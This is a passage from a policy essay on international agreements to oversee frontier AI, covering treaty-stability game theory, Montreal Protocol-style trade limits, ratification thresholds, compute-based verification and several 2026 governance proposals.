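| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none left) |

The smallest group whose members gain has four states, and it is stable. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would quit too and every state would get 0. Leaving would reduce the first state's payoff from 0.5 to 0, so it stays.

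A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 from outside, so it doesn't join. The ten states would gain the most in total if they all joined, at 6.5 each, but that group is unstable. A state that left would get 9, because the other nine would still do better by continuing to cooperate than by stopping. The stable group of four produces a total gain of 26 across the ten states, compared with 65 if all of them took part. Barrett found more generally that treaties of this kind attract many members only when cooperation adds little.

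Real states differ, and in AI the differences make the problem worse. Suppose one of the ten states accounts for as much of the danger as the other nine combined. If it restrained, every state would receive a benefit of 9, and it would give up 31.5, at the same rate as before. If it stays out of the agreement, the others face the same choice as in the original example. Four of them restrain, and every state receives a benefit of 4 out of a possible 18.

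The large state would lose 22.5 by restraining its developers, so it won't do so out of self-interest. But the other nine states would gain 81 between them. Each could give it 2.5 to cover its loss and still be far better off, so a bargain exists in principle. It is harder to identify what the nine could offer that the United States would want.

The example also assumes that each state's restraint helps by the same amount whatever the others do. That is plausible for fraud or ordinary cybercrime, where fewer careless developers mean less harm, but less plausible if a single careless release would be enough to give terrorists a biological weapon. Nine careful states might then gain almost nothing until the tenth joined. No state would want to start alone, but once all ten had joined, none would want to leave, because leaving would cut its payoff from 6.5 to 0. For a danger of that kind, payments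 and penalties matter less than whether each government believes that the danger is real and that the others are complying.

### Trade limits on states that stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Article 4 required members to stop importing those chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Bans on exports, and on products that contained the chemicals, came later. A country that stayed out would therefore lose both customers and suppliers, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

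The same device works in the example once enough states are members. Suppose each member's trade ban costs an outsider 0.5. With four members, a fifth state would get 2 outside and 1.5 inside, so it would still stay out. With six members, a seventh state would get 3 outside and 3.5 inside, so it would join, and the remaining three would have even more reason to follow. These calculations leave out what the bans cost the members, which in AI could be a lot.

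The ozone treaty had other advantages. The United States, one of the largest producers, had pushed for it, and chemical companies were close to having substitutes. The treaty's trade limits mainly brought in countries that had little of the industry, so they are weak evidence that a trade ban could bring in a country that dominates an industry.

For AI, the trade limits could apply to chips, computing power or the models themselves.

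*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a rule on chip imports similar to Article 4. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This would give almost every country a strong reason to regulate, except the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. A coalition without the United States would have to rely on its control of manufacturing. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of the chips. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments would have to act together against their main security partner, and China would object to Taiwan joining any treaty as a state. A ban also would not stop American data centres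 from using the chips they already have.

Members could refuse to rent data centres to developers from countries outside the agreement. This threat would have little effect on the United States, because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. It would have more effect on a country with ambitious developers but few chips.

**Model access.** Members could make safety a condition of sale, as the EU already does. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that President Macron has suggested requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can enter a market. At the same meeting, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a country should be able to cut off a model it has bought if there is an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados can't get such terms from a frontier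 developer on its own, but it might as one of 50 buyers with the same contract.

The Montreal Protocol also had an exemption that would suit AI well. A country that had not joined was exempt from the trade limits if the parties found that it was complying anyway. An AI agreement could extend this exemption to companies. Members would allow sales by American developers that passed their tests and block sales by those that failed, whatever the US government's position.

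### Entry thresholds and payments

In the trade example, the treaty stalls between four and seven members. Its drafters could avoid this by making it binding only once seven states have ratified it. No state would then have to bear the burden of restraint in a group too small to last.

Drafters can also tie the threshold for entry into force to the states that matter most. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, and none has to come from a country with a frontier developer.

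Requiring countries with a set share of the world's computing power to ratify an AI agreement before it takes effect would be risky. The United States has about three-quarters of the known capacity and China has 15%, so any threshold above 25% would give Washington a veto, and any threshold above 10% would require at least one of the two to ratify. The nuclear test ban treaty was adopted in 1996 but still has not taken effect, because some of the countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a milder version of this problem. After the United States refused to ratify it, the treaty could not reach its threshold without Russia, which used its position to win European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

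A safer design would have two stages. Duties that are worthwhile even with few members, such as sharing incident reports, would apply early. More burdensome duties, such as delaying a model that crosses a threshold, would take effect only after enough of the leading developers' governments had joined.

Payments helped bring more countries into the ozone treaty. In 1990 the richer parties agreed to set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

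Many governments would welcome a similar bargain on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's July dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes linking the two in a single framework agreement with detailed annexes. Countries would join a common system for evaluating frontier models and get fairer access to the technology.

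Such payments would bring in countries that use AI, but would do little to persuade the United States, which doesn't need a subsidy, or China, which is itself offering other countries help with AI. Each might instead want assurance that the other had slowed down too, which only verification can provide.

### What inspectors could and could not check

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start from computing power, because inspectors can count chips and visit the buildings that house them.

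Suppose a treaty required states to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order and in California's law. A typical AI chip of 2023 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which perhaps 40% would go to useful work. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would cross the threshold in about 29 days. If inspectors could account for 90,000 of them, the missing 10,000 could still cross it in under ten months. So besides finding the large sites, inspectors would also have to establish that few chips are missing and that the rest are being used as their owner declared.

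*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out how this accounting might work. A state or company declares how it is using its large clusters, and a verifier checks that permitted activities account for all of that use. The study proposes counting computing power rather than electricity or algorithms because this can be less intrusive. It describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. But many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined state.

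*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of what governments could do before new hardware is available. Physical access can often replace missing technology. If inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and see how they are connected, they have less need for a tamper-proof device that reports the same facts.

| What a treaty might require | With present means | What is missing |
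|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres | Satellite images, power records and site visits can find most of them | A reliable way to find many small sites working together |
| Declare chip holdings | Sales records and physical counts can check them | Records of chips that smugglers or resellers have moved |
| Keep training runs below a limit | Inspectors can compare logs with a site's capacity and interview staff | Tested devices that confirm what chips are computing without exposing secrets |
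| Test a model before release | Outside experts can test it if they have access | Proof that the developer supplied the strongest version |
| Limit use inside the company | Interviews, logs and whistleblowers may reveal breaches | A continuous check that companies and states would accept |
| Prevent the spread of stolen weights | Inspectors can review security before a theft | Any way to find and recover every copy |

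States can verify the size of a training run more reliably than the danger of the resulting model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a limit on training computation as a stand-in for a direct test of safety, because AI safety is not yet well enough understood for states to verify that a system is safe. The limit becomes a less reliable stand-in as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. Even a perfectly verified limit on training would not have stopped the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened while companies were testing their models.

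Current verification methods could therefore support an agreement to declare large clusters, report large training runs and admit outside testers, but not yet a treaty in which the United States and China each relied for its security on the other having stopped a particular kind of research. The political obstacle may be just as large, because neither government would readily let the other's inspectors in, and the same American data centres can serve both companies and intelligence agencies. Belfield's arrangement would make inspection easier to accept, since an international agency would mainly check that each national regulator was doing its job.

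### The proposals on the table

Four proposals from 2026 are more ambitious than the existing instruments, but none would yet put a legal duty on a frontier developer.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What it binds so far | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Testing before release, common standards, perhaps an international institution | Nothing | Neither signed at launch |
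| UN Secretary-General's risk management framework, November 2026 | Shared safety measures, common testing, independent oversight | Nothing; talks have yet to begin | Both are UN members |
| Manchester Compact, for 2027 | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks, beneficial use | Nothing; Britain plans to publish draft standards | Both are in the G20 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Help with AI for developing countries, industrial cooperation, support for the UN | States that ratify its founding agreement | China founded it; the United States is outside |

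Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in September during the UN General Assembly, with leaders from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. They ask companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

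The text uses the word "mandatory" in its request to companies, but it doesn't ask legislatures to pass the law that would make testing mandatory. The proposed institution is more interesting because no existing AI body has the job of enabling verification. However, the institution would only call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, and the signatories haven't suggested that it could stop a release.

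Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea were also missing from the signatories at the launch, but cautions that not signing is different from opposing the idea. The signatories still have some leverage because they include the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, the United Arab Emirates, which plans to build data centres, and the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act.

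Støre said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes of receiving a text message (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Carney has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. In a statement, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted practical solutions to follow quickly (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

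**The UN framework.** At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with "independent, credible oversight", as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) paraphrased it. According to allAfrica, he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that can't manage this alone. The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also extend to AI companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

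As proposed, this would cover more of the lost oversight than the other three proposals. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take it up. His request also doesn't specify whether the framework would be a treaty, and agreement among 193 countries is slow. Philippe Metzger, who heads a body that sets international standards for electrical technology, says in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI* that in a more fragmented world it is "much more difficult to reach consensus".

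The Prime Minister's Office describes four "guardrails" in the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have reason to trust that AI is used for good purposes and kept from bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards will matter more than the guardrails, which a government could endorse without changing anything. A standard that specified which tests a developer must run, and who sees the results, would give other countries something to copy into law. The G20 has the right members, since the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. But it works by consensus and its declarations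 aren't treaties, so the Compact would probably be soft law, with wording acceptable to Washington.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the only one of the four based on a treaty. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the founding members. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, in a decision published in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

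The organisation's legal form is strong, but its priority is to help developing countries build and use AI, not to restrain developers. A Chinese state television report, carried by 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), says that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. In Barrett's terms, the organisation offers members benefits and requires almost nothing of them, which makes it easy to join and of little use for oversight. It could still matter later if China accepts common tests through it. Kazakhstan has signed both the Chinese agreement and the September call, so governments don't yet see the two as rivals.

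### A coalition without the United States or China

Supporters of going ahead can point out that the small group in Barrett's example still makes all ten states safer, because its four members restrain their developers. A real coalition could also train evaluators, agree on how to classify incidents, and write one set of conditions for selling a model to its members. None of this work depends on where frontier models come from, and a later American government that wanted to return to oversight could use it.

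Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) makes a related case for starting with narrow coalitions of governments and companies. Its examples are watermarks, deepfake detection, and safeguards against AI-generated sexual exploitation. These are not closely tied to frontier oversight, but a group that had agreed on one technical standard would find it easier to agree on the next.

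Sceptics answer that states outside such a coalition have about nine-tenths of the known computing power. Its members could slow down their own developers, such as Cohere in Canada, and lose customers to American and Chinese companies that had accepted no limits. The same dangerous models would then still exist, and there would be fewer careful developers. The coalition might also give governments an excuse to do nothing more, just as some states seem to have ratified human-rights treaties for the praise.

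Members would also depend on outsiders for the models they were trying to regulate. When the United States forced Anthropic's latest models offline in June, Macron had no way to reverse the decision. He welcomed the US recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*.

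The sceptics are right about dangers that a single developer can cause. If one American or Chinese company releases a model that can help start a pandemic, an agreement among 20 other countries not to release such models will hardly matter. Only an agreement that includes both the American and Chinese governments could deal with that danger properly, and the United States would have to see it as a threat to itself, as it did with nuclear testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security preserved America's lead. As long as officials in Washington believe they can preserve it this way, they have little reason to negotiate.

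But the objection about lost customers applies only to a coalition that restrains its own developers and leaves foreign ones alone. If members apply the same conditions to every model sold on their territory, a careless American company gains no advantage there over a careful Canadian one. Such a coalition is worth having even without the two leading states, provided it is large enough for developers to want its business and its members share what their regulators learn. The EU already has the market and the legal powers. It would gain most from partners that supply what it lacks, above all Britain, for its testers, and Japan and South Korea, for their role in making chips. None of the three had signed the September call when it was launched.
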